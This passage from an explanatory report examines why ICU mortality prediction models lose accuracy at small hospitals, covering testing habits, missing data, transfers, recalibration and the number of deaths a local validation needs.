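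By contrast, timing and frequency improved the predictions of models trained on eICU, both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. The benefit remained when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients, so a larger sample can't explain it. The models probably learned which patterns were dependable by training on records from hospitals with different habits, though the databases also differ in other ways. Some statistical methods, such as anchor regression, use differences between training hospitals for a similar purpose.

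Differences in record-keeping matter for models such as the one in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025), which uses the number of laboratory tests in the first 24 hours as a sign of how intensively staff were treating the patient. Its data come from eICU, a multi-hospital database, which is a safer source for this input than a single hospital.

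### How much do testing habits differ?

*A descriptive study of routine laboratory testing in intensive care unit* (Allyn, Devineau and colleagues, 2022) counted routine blood tests in 138,734 eICU stays. After adjustment for severity, diagnosis, type of ICU and other factors, patients at teaching hospitals had about 20% more chemistry tests and about 19% more blood counts per day than patients at other hospitals.

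Most small hospitals are not teaching hospitals, so a model from a teaching hospital will probably have fewer test results to use there. But 90% of patients had at least one routine test on their first day, so flags for these common tests will usually have the same value everywhere. Tests that are less routine are a bigger concern. In the Boston data that Sharafoddini and colleagues used, more than 60% of patients had no lactate or liver enzyme results on a given day.

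Few studies have directly measured how complete records are in small and rural hospitals. Allyn and colleagues listed hospitals' bed numbers but did not examine whether bed numbers affected the amount of testing. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) is about missing data in ICU mortality prediction, but it includes only the 82 eICU hospitals with at least 500 records. The likely gaps in a small hospital's records must therefore mostly be inferred from its equipment and staffing.

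### How often staff record a value

Many models, including APACHE II and the Duke model, use the highest or lowest value in a day. These extremes depend on how many readings are taken, so a patient who is checked more often tends to look sicker than an equally ill patient who is checked less. Suppose a patient's heart rate varies at random around 90 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of six independent readings will average about 103, and the highest of 24 about 109.

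Recording rates can differ greatly between datasets. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) used data from Bern, where monitors supplied some values every two minutes. In MIMIC-III, the same values appeared about once an hour.

Pike tested how sensitive models are to such differences by removing measurements from eICU records and recalculating the inputs. Among models trained and tested on complete records, those that used the timing and frequency of measurements did better. When only a quarter of the measurements remained in the test records, they did worse than models without those inputs. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the advantage, but the retrained models did worse on complete records. The mismatch between training and test records was therefore more to blame than the sparseness itself. However, Pike removed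 measurements at random, while nurses are more likely to skip a check on a patient who seems stable.

Staff in the same hospital can also check some patients more often than others for reasons other than illness. After adjusting for severity and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues estimated that white patients had 11.7 temperature readings in their first 24 hours and Black patients had 9.7. A model that treats frequent checks as a sign of danger could therefore predict different risks for equally ill patients.

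### Codes, units and device software

Before a model can run at a new hospital, someone has to match its inputs to the local record. Hyland and colleagues merged 710 variables into 209 because the Bern system stored the same thing under several names. For example, it had separate identifiers for temperatures from different probes and for different dilutions of the same drug.

Unit errors can be large but are fairly easy to find. A creatinine of 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 micromoles per litre, so a model built for one unit will receive an absurd value if given the other. Software defaults are harder to notice. In Bern, staff had to label each blood-gas sample as arterial or venous, and some venous samples kept the system's default label of arterial. Venous blood contains less oxygen, so the mistake could make a patient's lungs appear to be failing. Staff also sometimes typed height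 into the weight field, or weight into the height field. The researchers wrote a separate correction for each error, but a hospital with different software would have different defaults and need different corrections.

A model can still work after a hospital changes its software. The Boston hospital replaced its CareVue recording system with MetaVision, and Pike tested models from the first period on patients from the second. Trends, timing and frequency all still improved predictions. Because the staff and building were largely the same, this suggests that recording habits matter more than the software, though evidence from one hospital isn't enough to be sure.

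Diagnosis codes also have problems. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date on a diabetes code shows when a doctor diagnosed the disease, not when it began, and that billing rules can influence which code a doctor picks. They cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses.

Such errors can affect estimates of mortality even when most records are right. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automated selection of pneumonia patients with a carefully checked set. The results were broadly similar, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the estimated mortality. The implausible cardiac-arrest entries in Seoul may be another example.

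### Notes and time stamps

Staff often write important facts in free text, such as "confused since this morning". A model that uses only structured fields will miss this unless someone also enters a consciousness score. Software can extract such facts from notes, but then the predictions depend on local wording and abbreviations.

Hospitals can also record structured scores differently. Pike had to leave out the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades a patient's eye, verbal and movement responses, because MIMIC and eICU differ in how they record its parts and how they code responses that staff could not assess. This is a serious omission for a mortality model, since APACHE II and SAPS II both use the scale.

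A laboratory result has at least two timestamps, one for when staff took the sample and one for when the result entered the record. In Bern, staff could enter the sampling time by hand, and Hyland and colleagues found time errors in 8% of admissions, including wrong months and years.

Even when recorded times are correct, testing a model on old records can overstate its accuracy. A small hospital may send some samples to an outside laboratory and wait hours for the results. If researchers use the sampling time, the model receives results before staff had them, an advantage it will not have in live use. Delays particularly affect models that rely on timing. When Pike removed the last 12 hours of data, the prediction error of the model with timing and frequency rose more than four times as much as that of the model with trends alone. Both increases were measured against removing the same number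 of readings at random.

### Filling the gaps

Many algorithms need a number in every field, so developers must decide what to enter when a result is missing. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, covers several options. Developers can enter a fixed value, estimate the result from the patient's other data, or generate several plausible values (multiple imputation). They can also add a flag for each missing result.

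Replacing a missing test result with a normal value is sensible where doctors test everyone they are worried about, but at a hospital without a lactate analyser, it makes a patient in shock look healthier. Estimating the result from other measurements may help, but the estimates are based on tested patients, who may differ from untested ones in ways the record does not show.

A model can still use the fact that a test was not done, even without a missing-value flag. If software enters −1 for every missing lactate, the −1 identifies the patients who had no test. An ordinary-looking fill value can also identify them if few real results equal it exactly, because a decision tree can separate that number from its neighbours.

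Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*. When doctors' decisions to test depend on the patient's actual lactate, the records alone aren't enough to determine how lactate is distributed among untested patients. So no calculation on those records alone can separate how much of the predictive information comes from the lactate level and how much from the decision to measure it.

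Comparing hospitals does not solve the problem either. In a worked example by Shahin and colleagues, patients with the same summarized record have death rates 9.6 percentage points apart at two hospitals, although the biology is identical, because the summary hides differences in how sick the patients are. Testing every patient removes the effect of ordering decisions, a good reason to prefer inputs that all hospitals measure in everyone. The proof limits what researchers can conclude about causes, but a model can still predict well without separating the two sources of information, as long as testing habits stay the same.

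Filling in missing values according to whether patients died is wrong for a model that predicts death. In *Compact machine learning model for the accurate prediction of first 24-hour survival* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), about 27% of patients had no lactate value. The researchers filled the gaps with one median for patients who died and another for those who survived, and then divided the patients into training and test groups, so the filled-in values in both groups carried information about the outcome. Their best models had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 in four test scenarios, but some of that accuracy may come from this information. A hospital using the model could not fill gaps this way, because it would not yet know whether the patient would survive.

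### Treatments as signs of risk

Treatments cause much the same problem as test orders. Doctors give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to patients whose circulation is failing, so their use marks a high risk of death. Vasopressors were among the more common inputs in the review *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, used in 7 of 84 studies.

The size of that risk depends on when doctors prescribe the drug. Suppose the hospital where a model was developed gives a vasopressor to 10% of its patients, and 40% of those who get it die. A second hospital with identical patients treats the same 10%, plus another 15% who are less ill, of whom 10% die. Of every 100 patients there, 25 get the drug and 5.5 of those die, a death rate of 22%. The model would still link the drug with a 40% risk. At a small hospital that transfers patients before they need vasopressors, the input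 would be blank even for a patient who was rapidly getting worse.

The older scores are also affected, because SOFA gives points for vasopressors and its highest lung scores require breathing support. Breathing support is hard to compare between databases, and Pike left it out of the models tested on eICU because the data did not allow a matching definition of a ventilation episode.

Leaving out treatments may barely reduce a model's accuracy. Several heart drugs were among the most important inputs to Hyland and colleagues' model, but two of them, levosimendan and theophylline, were not available in MIMIC-III. The researchers built a smaller model without these drugs, using 17 variables instead of 112, and its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.940 for the full model. It also transferred well from Bern to Boston, where retraining improved it only slightly. But the model predicts circulatory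 failure, which they defined by lactate, blood pressure and drugs for the circulation. A few variables may be enough to predict that outcome but not death.

### A cancer model with few predictions at network clinics

Differences in testing can also prevent a model from making any predictions. Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, describe a model that estimates the risk of death within 90 days. It was built at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, from the records of 28,484 patients. The model makes a prediction only when new results arrive from certain laboratory tests.

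The model's predictions were better than oncologists' answers about outpatients whose solid tumours had spread. When the model was set to catch about the same share of deaths as the oncologists (30%), 60% of the patients it flagged died within 90 days, compared with 35% of those the oncologists flagged.

But of the 3,099 predictions in the comparison, 2,972 (95.9%) came from the academic centre and only 127 (4.1%) from its community clinics. Zachariah and colleagues left out most of the oncologists' answers from network sites because the model needed tests that staff there seldom ordered. They also did not yet have full access to the community network's records, and they do not separate the effects of the two problems.

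The model's AUROC of 0.81 therefore comes almost entirely from the academic centre. At the overall death rate of 14.4%, the 127 clinic predictions would include only about 18 deaths. These patients were not in intensive care, where frequent blood tests make such a complete failure less likely. Staff can see when a prediction is missing, but they may not notice when a model fills gaps in the data and produces a wrong one.

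### What shared data standards can fix

Two widely used standards address part of the problem. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a format for exchanging health records between computer systems. The OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) common data model gives research databases the same tables and vocabulary. Both can reduce the work of matching names, codes and units, which the Duke team had to do before its model could run on live data.

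Neither standard determines which patients doctors test, how often nurses record a temperature or when a patient gets a vasopressor. Two hospitals could both store their lactate results correctly in OMOP format even if one tested 30% of its patients and the other tested everyone. A venous sample labelled as arterial would stay mislabelled after conversion unless someone checked it.

*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) shows that models can lose accuracy at other hospitals even when the software is the same. Three German hospitals used one tool to train models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on a common set of inputs, and their record systems sent requests to the models in FHIR format. The models' average AUROC at discharge was 0.942 at the hospital where they were trained and 0.863 at the others.

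That loss may overstate the problem for mortality models. Sun used discharge diagnosis codes to identify patients with each condition, so coding habits could affect the outcome as well as the inputs. Hospitals are much less likely to disagree about whether a patient died.

Using only inputs that both hospitals have does not fully solve the problem either. In *When Validation Fails* (2025), a blood pressure prediction model limited to shared inputs did worse at another institution than predicting the average for everyone. After recalibration, it did only slightly better than predicting the average.

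Shared standards make it easier to count missing data. If developers published the percentage of their patients who had each test, a small hospital could compare those figures with its own records before using the model. About 100 admissions are enough to distinguish a testing rate of 30% from one of 60%, so the hospital could make this comparison without waiting for deaths to accumulate.

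## How do a different mix of patients and a lower death rate affect the predictions?

A model could perform differently at two hospitals that order the same tests and record the results identically, because the hospitals differ in case mix, the make-up of their patients by age, illness and severity. Small hospitals often transfer their sickest patients to a larger centre. This changes the case mix of the patients who stay and reduces the number of deaths the small hospital records.

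A hospital's death rate depends heavily on which patients it treats. In 132 public ICUs in Australia and New Zealand, in-hospital mortality was 10.3% among all ICU patients, 13.2% among unplanned admissions and 22.4% among unplanned admissions on a ventilator (Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues, 2026, *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*). The paper's measure of how alike patients in the same ICU are implies that death rates varied between ICUs with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The paper does not compare death rates by hospital size.

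### Who leaves, and which deaths go unrecorded

Transfers explain part of the difference in death rates between rural and urban hospitals. In *Cirrhosis outcomes on rurality and weekend admissions revisited*, which uses a national sample of US hospital stays, 7.46% of patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) died at rural hospitals and 9.35% at urban ones. Excluding patients who were transferred to another acute hospital narrowed the gap from 1.89 to 1.58 percentage points. This may understate the effect of transfers, because the exclusion removes patients who counted as survivors only because they left alive, but doesn't add the deaths that rural hospitals would have had if their sickest patients had stayed.

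However, hospitals also transfer less sick patients. *Circumstantial risk factors for death after intensive care unit-to-unit inter-hospital transfer* counts 17,662 transfers between Swedish ICUs over five years. Of the 4,327 that staff had registered correctly, half were for clinical reasons, 31% were for lack of capacity and 19% were to return patients towards home. Patients moved for lack of capacity had higher severity scores than those moved for clinical reasons. *Does interhospital transfer improve outcome of acute myocardial infarction?* found that Medicare patients with heart attacks who changed hospitals had lower mortality than those who stayed. If a small hospital sends away the patients most likely to benefit from a procedure and keeps the frailest, its remaining patients could be at higher risk than average.

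The larger hospitals that receive these patients have the opposite problem. In a study summarized in *Does ICU Benchmarking Really Work?*, 34% of patients from another ICU died, compared with 17% of direct admissions, and SAPS II did not account for the excess. Relias Media's *The Downside of Accepting Critically Ill Patients in Transfer* reports that comparisons at the University of Michigan wrongly suggested too many deaths when they ignored where patients came from. One reason may be that treatment before the transfer can improve a patient's measurements more than their chances of survival. In *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden*, which tests a model for children in intensive care, transferred children had an average predicted risk of death of 7.5% at the first ICU but 6.6% at the second.

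In-hospital mortality doesn't count deaths after a transfer or after discharge to home or a nursing home. *Hospital Factors Associated With Discharge Bias in ICU Performance Measurement* covers 43,830 ICU patients at 134 Pennsylvania hospitals in 2008. The average risk-adjusted death rate was 9.6% in hospital and 12.7% within 30 days, and the gap was wider at small hospitals than at large ones. At those average rates, a model that predicted 30-day deaths perfectly would have an SMR of 0.76 when checked against in-hospital deaths.

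Most of the deaths that in-hospital counts miss may have little to do with transfers. In *Comparing hospital mortality*, Kristoffersen, Helgeland and colleagues (2012) linked Norwegian hospital records to the national death register for patients with heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures. About 2% of deaths within 30 days occurred at a hospital other than the first, while 11% of deaths after heart attacks, 16.5% after strokes and 51% after hip fractures occurred outside hospital. Counting only in-hospital deaths moved 18% to 28% of hospitals to a different mortality category (high, medium or low). The study was not specific to ICU patients, for whom transfers may matter more.

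A low recorded death rate at a small hospital therefore does not prove that its patients are at low risk. *Association of Rural and Critical Access Hospital Status With Patient Outcomes* compared 473,152 matched Medicare patients and found similar risk-adjusted 30-day mortality after rural and urban emergency visits.

### Why a correct model can rank patients less well

An invented example separates the two effects of transfers. One hospital receives 800 patients with a 2% risk of death and 200 with a 50% risk, and the model predicts both risks correctly. A second hospital receives the same mix of patients but transfers 150 of the high-risk ones, so any deaths among them occur elsewhere.

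| Hospital | Patients counted | Recorded deaths | SMR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 1,000 | 116 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Transfers 150 and leaves them out of the test | 850 | 41 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Transfers 150 and counts them as survivors | 1,000 | 41 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Leaving out the transferred patients lowers the AUROC by 0.08, although every predicted risk is still right. The remaining patients are more alike, so a larger share of the deaths (16 of 41, instead of 16 of 116) occurs among low-risk patients, whom the model cannot distinguish from low-risk survivors.

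Counting transferred patients as survivors makes the model look even worse, and recalibrating it on those records would be dangerous. Only 25 of the 200 high-risk patients have a recorded death, so the hospital would lower their predicted risk from 50% to 12.5%. Staff most need to identify these patients early because many of them need a transfer.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used simulations to show how case mix affects the AUROC. They built models with one input and tested them on new patients for whom the input had the same effect but varied 25% less. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The AUROC can also stay the same when a model's weights are wrong for the new patients. In another simulation, the input varied 50% more but its effect was a third weaker, and the AUROC stayed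 at 0.92. It would have reached 0.96 if the original weights had still been correct, although a model with the right weights for these patients would have been expected to do no better than 0.92.

To separate the effect of case mix from that of wrong model weights, Nieboer and colleagues calculate the AUROC that a model would have at the new hospital if all its predicted risks were correct. They randomly simulate whether each new patient dies, using the patient's predicted risk as the probability, and repeat this at least 100 times. The calculation doesn't require data on who actually died. An observed AUROC well below the calculated one points to wrong weights, while a close match suggests that any change came from the case mix.

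Nieboer and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement responses and pupil reactions. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study, the AUROC was 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected for its mix of patients, so less varied patients explain the fall. In another, it was 0.69 when 0.77 was expected, which indicates a fault in the model. A simpler statistical test had found no problem in ten of the studies, but they concluded that incorrect weights in the model had substantially affected the AUROC in eight of them.

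### More false alarms where fewer patients die

A lower death rate can also make a model's alarms less reliable. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | Death rate 12% | Death rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 120 | 30 |
| Correct alarms | 96 | 24 |
| False alarms | 132 | 146 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 42% | 14% |

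The hospital with the lower death rate has three-quarters fewer deaths than the other, but it has only slightly fewer alarms, 170 compared with 228. Its staff get about six false alarms for each correct one, compared with 1.4 at the other hospital. To match the other hospital, where 42% of alarms are correct, without missing more deaths, the model would need a specificity of about 96.6%. The community hospitals near Duke showed the same pattern.

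The lower death rate does make it more reassuring when the model does not flag a patient. Among unflagged patients, 0.7% die at the hospital with the 3% death rate and 3.1% die at the other hospital.

### The recalibration formula

To recalibrate a model, a hospital uses the equation behind the calibration slope, in which logit is another name for log-odds:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

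The number a corrects predictions that are too high or too low overall, and a negative value lowers every predicted risk. The number b, the calibration slope, corrects the spread of the predictions.

If two hospitals differ only in their death rate, b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the ratio of their odds of death. This follows from Bayes' rule, by which a patient's odds of death are the hospital's overall odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how common the patient's measurements are among people who die, divided by how common they are among people who survive. If it is the same at both hospitals, only the overall odds need to change.

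For a model that moves from a hospital with 12% mortality to one with 3%, the calculation is:

- The odds of death are 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136 at the old hospital and 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031 at the new one.
- The ratio of new to old odds is 0.227, so a = ln(0.227) = −1.48.
- A predicted risk of 30% is odds of 0.429. Multiplying by 0.227 gives 0.097, which is a risk of about 9%.

If the new hospital acts on corrected risks above 30%, it will flag only patients whose old prediction was above about 65%. This reduces false alarms, but the hospital will also flag fewer of the patients who die.

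Changing a alone often isn't enough. *COMBIO* (2026) presents short formulas based on routine blood tests. One, which predicts mortality, was fitted to MIMIC-IV and had a calibration slope of 0.69 on eICU. With that slope, if one patient's predicted odds of death are ten times another's, the true odds are only about five times as high, and changing a can't correct that ratio.

The Swedish study of children shows an error in the other direction. The model ranked patients very well (AUROC 0.93) but predicted too many deaths, with an overall SMR of 0.69. The overprediction was worse in the half of admissions with the lowest predicted risks, where the SMR was 0.27, than in the other half, where it was 0.74. Shifting the predictions to match the total number of deaths would still leave the SMR in the low-risk half at about 0.4.

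### When the patients who die are different too

The correction based on death rates assumes that patients who die have the same mix of measurements at both hospitals, and that survivors do too. Transfers can make this assumption false. In the invented example, high-risk patients account for 86% of deaths at the hospital that keeps everyone, but 61% of deaths among patients who stay at the hospital that transfers some.

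The death rate is 4.8% among the patients who stay and 11.6% at the hospital that keeps everyone, so the formula gives a = −0.95. This correction lowers the 50% risk to 28% and the 2% risk to 0.8%. The model would then predict about 20 deaths, when 41 occur. Its predictions were right before the correction because its inputs already reflected the hospital's fewer high-risk patients.

If staff in this example act on predicted risks above 30%, half of the flagged patients at each hospital die and the other half are false alarms, even though the hospitals' death rates differ. With the changed case mix, however, the model misses more of the deaths, and its sensitivity falls from 86% to 61%. After the mistaken correction, the model would flag no patients at this threshold.

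In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that a different mix of patients affects diagnostic and prognostic models differently because the direction of cause and effect differs. In diagnosis, a disease causes the signs that a model uses. If the disease becomes rarer but produces the same signs, AUROC stays the same and calibration changes, as the death-rate correction assumes. In prognosis, characteristics such as age influence a later outcome. If the mix of characteristics changes but their effects do not, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated and its AUROC changes.

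Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 external validations of models for heart and circulatory disease. The variance of the changes in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is limited because only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models and the data did not include calibration.

Mortality models are often poorly calibrated at new hospitals, although the theory suggests that their calibration should survive a change in case mix because they predict a later outcome. Some were already miscalibrated where they were developed, but differences between hospitals that the inputs do not capture probably also contribute. Many inputs are signs of a hidden illness that also causes death. For example, high lactate can be a sign of shock. If the hidden illness differs between hospitals, van Amsterdam's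 framework guarantees neither stable calibration nor a stable AUROC.

### Telling a change in patients from a fault in the model

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose three steps for working out why a model performs differently on new patients:

1. Measure how much the new patients differ from the original ones. One way is to fit a "membership model" that tries to tell which group each patient came from. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the groups are very similar. Another is to compare the average and spread of the log-odds that the original model predicts in each group. A lower average means less severe illness, and a narrower spread means that patients are harder to rank.
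2. Measure the model's AUROC and calibration on the new patients.
3. Interpret the second step in light of the first. Good results on similar patients show only that the findings are reproducible, while good results on different patients are evidence that the model transfers. Poor calibration may need only a new a, or a new a and b. If individual inputs have different effects in the new group, the model needs more extensive changes.

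They tried the steps on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. The model was fitted to 1,295 primary care patients, 22% of whom had a clot, and had an AUROC of 0.79. The table adds the value of *a* expected from the clot rates alone, for comparison with the value fitted to each group's patients.

| New patients | Membership AUROC | Clot rate | AUROC | b | a from clot rates | Fitted a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
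| Primary care, group 1 | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.90 | −0.39 | −0.52 |
| Primary care, group 2 | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.64 | −0.05 |
| Secondary care | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Group 1's patients were much like the original ones but had fewer clots, and a correction based on clot rates alone was roughly right. Group 2 had even fewer clots but needed almost no correction, because the model's inputs already reflected the difference. For example, 46% of these patients had an abnormal D-dimer (a clotting test), compared with 69% of the original patients. A correction based on clot rates would have needlessly cut their predicted odds by nearly half.

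The secondary care patients had almost the same clot rate as the original ones, yet the model's predictions were too low. Debray and colleagues suggest that the model lacked important inputs. The AUROC rose in both this group and group 2, where predicted risks were more spread out. This is a diagnostic model, so the numbers don't apply to mortality, but the example shows that a correction based only on outcome rates can be misleading.

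A model does not necessarily fail when patients differ greatly from those used to develop it. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* applies the membership test to groups of patients with bleeding around the brain. The membership AUROC was above 0.70 in most groups, yet the prediction model still ranked their patients satisfactorily. Calibration was much less dependable. The average intercept was −0.06, close to the ideal of 0, but in one group it was −1.40, which means the model severely overestimated risk there.

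The full method needs individual records from the development hospital, which a small hospital will rarely have. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the average and standard deviation of their model's predicted log-odds. A small hospital could compare these with the same figures for its own patients before it had recorded any deaths.

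## Can a small hospital test a model on its own patients?

A small hospital can check a model's inputs and the spread of its predictions within weeks, because neither check depends on which patients die. Measuring the accuracy of the predictions requires many deaths, and a small hospital with 200 ICU admissions a year and an 8% death rate among them has only 16 a year. That is enough to detect a model that has failed badly, but too few to measure a loss of accuracy of the usual size.

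### How to run the test

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, recommend testing a model at every site before use and again at regular intervals. They suggest starting with the hospital's past records and then running the model in "silent mode", in which software stores the predictions without showing them to staff. For a mortality model, the procedure could look like this:

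1. Before looking at any results, write down the model's version, its inputs, the outcome and the threshold for an alarm. Death within 30 days is a better outcome than death in hospital if the hospital can trace the patients it transfers.
2. Run the model on past admissions, giving it only the results that staff had at the time of each prediction.
3. Run the same version silently on live records, and count the patients for whom it makes no prediction.
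4. Compare predicted with observed deaths, then calculate the AUROC, the calibration slope and the numbers of correct and false alarms.
5. Repeat the comparison for patients with no earlier records and for any other group in which the model may do worse.
6. Repeat the whole test at set intervals, and after any change to the model, the record system or the laboratory.

A hospital should choose the threshold before testing the model, because with only 16 deaths, a hospital that tries many thresholds will find one that looks good by luck. Each new version of the model also needs a new test. If the supplier updates the model every two years, the hospital will see only about 32 deaths under each version.

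The silent period is useful because staff can't yet act on the predictions. Once they can, they may save some of the patients the model correctly flagged, and those patients will count as false alarms.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, followed a similar sequence with the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI). The EDI, which comes with the Epic record system, uses a score from 0 to 100 to estimate an inpatient's risk of deteriorating or dying. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the network set up a committee in February 2023 to test the EDI at its flagship hospital. The committee checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, and made adjustments because the tool was too sensitive. A pilot began there in May, and three more hospitals with differently staffed emergency teams tried the tool later that year.

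A small hospital could copy much of this, since counting alerts doesn't require data on deaths. If a model flags 20% of 200 patients, the long-run rate is probably within 6 percentage points of that, close enough to plan the workload. Sensitivity, the share of deaths the model catches, is much harder to measure. If the true sensitivity is 80%, an estimate based on 16 deaths could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.

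### What 16 deaths can show

The margin of error for an AUROC can be worked out before the test starts. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, use a formula from the statistician R. G. Newcombe, in which θ is the true AUROC, φ is the death rate and N is the number of patients:

variance = θ(1 − θ) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × (1 − θ)/(2 − θ) + (N/2 − 1) × θ/(1 + θ)] / [φ(1 − φ)N²]

For a true AUROC of 0.80, a death rate of 8% and 200 patients, the calculation is:

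- θ(1 − θ) is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.
- The first square bracket is 1 + 99 × 0.167 + 99 × 0.444 = 61.5.
- The second square bracket is 0.08 × 0.92 × 200² = 2,944.
- The variance is 0.16 × 61.5 / 2,944 = 0.00334, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.058.
- The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.058, or about ±0.11.

An older formula by Hanley and McNeil uses the actual numbers of deaths and survivors where Newcombe's uses half the total. It gives a margin of ±0.13. Both formulas are approximations, so a hospital planning a test would be wise to assume the wider margin.

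The table extends the calculation to longer periods and to two measures of calibration. It shows the range in which the measured value will usually fall if the model is working as intended.

| Deaths | Years needed | AUROC, if truly 0.80 | SMR, if truly 1 | Calibration slope, if truly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.63–1.60 | 0.50–1.50 |
| 48 | 3 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.76–1.31 | 0.71–1.29 |
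| 100 | 6.25 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.83–1.21 | 0.80–1.20 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.88–1.14 | 0.86–1.14 |

The SMR column takes the variance of the SMR's logarithm to be the survival rate divided by the number of deaths, a standard formula listed by Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*. The slope column relies on a stronger assumption, that the model's predicted log-odds follow bell curves of equal width among patients who die and patients who survive. Real predictions may not follow this pattern, so the slope ranges are rough.

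After 100 deaths, the margin for the AUROC is still about ±0.045 by Newcombe's formula and ±0.053 by the older formula. Both margins are larger than 0.037, the average loss in the 2025 review of external validations. Narrowing the margin to 0.037 would take about 150 deaths, or more than nine years. By then, the early patients would be a poor guide to current ones. At this death rate and AUROC, the margin is roughly 1.6 divided by the square root of the number of admissions, so halving it requires four times as many admissions.

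One year of data can still reveal failures much larger than the margin of error. A model with a true AUC of 0.80 would almost never score below 0.60 on a sample with 16 deaths, so a drop like the one in Amsterdam would be noticeable. So would severe overprediction. If the model predicted 32 deaths and 16 occurred, the SMR would be 0.5 with a 95% range of 0.31 to 0.80, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

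With so few deaths, good results are as doubtful as bad ones. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, describe a study that tested a model for death after chest surgery on data with eight deaths and reported an AUROC of 0.95. They also found a study of another model that had a single outcome event and reported an AUROC of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

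One small hospital has too few deaths to test a model on subgroups of its patients. If a quarter of its patients are new and die at the same rate as the others, it will record four deaths a year among them. After one year, the margin of error for their AUROC is about ±0.23, and reaching 100 deaths would take 25 years. The staff would probably learn more from reading the records of the few new patients who died, to see what the model lacked, than from the AUROC.

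Comparing two models on the same patients is somewhat easier than measuring either one alone. If a patient who died had looked healthy, both models will tend to rank that patient's risk too low, so part of the chance error cancels out. With 16 deaths and a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUROC estimates, the margin of error for the difference is about ±0.07, compared with ±0.16 if each model were tested on different patients. A hospital could therefore run a free score such as SAPS II alongside a commercial model during the silent period. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) did this at a much larger scale, comparing three commercial and three public warning scores on the same ward patients at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

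### Published guidance on sample size

The most common advice is to wait for at least 100 deaths. Collins and colleagues tested this with the records of more than two million patients of British general practices. They calculated the accuracy of six published models for heart disease and diabetes in the full dataset. They then drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 events to 1,000. Average errors became small at 75 to 100 events, but the confidence intervals for the AUROC-type measure became reliable only as the number approached 200. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

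Later work treats those numbers as too simple. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated validations with different death rates and different spreads of predicted risk, and found that precise estimates of calibration often need more than 200 events. The spread matters because the calibration slope is the slope of a fitted line, which is hard to estimate when the points are close together. A small hospital that transfers its sickest patients has fewer deaths to study, and its narrower spread of risks means it needs more of them to measure the slope equally well.

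Calibration usually determines how many patients a validation needs. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) worked through a model for the failure of mechanical heart valves, an outcome that affects 1.8% of patients. Measuring its AUROC and calibration precisely would take 9,835 patients with 177 events, because the calibration slope requires that many. By the rough method used for the table, a hospital with 16 deaths a year would also need about 176 deaths, or 11 years of data, to estimate the slope to within ±0.15.

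*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a much more common outcome, deterioration, which affected 43% of adults in hospital with COVID-19.

| What the test should measure precisely | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at a threshold of 10% | 38 | 16 |
| AUROC | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 30% | 407 | 175 |
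| Observed deteriorations divided by predicted | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 949 | 408 |

A hospital with 16 deaths should not take encouragement from the first row, because false alarms weigh more heavily in net benefit when the outcome is rare. In the heart-valve example, measuring net benefit at a threshold of 8% required 6,443 patients and 116 events.
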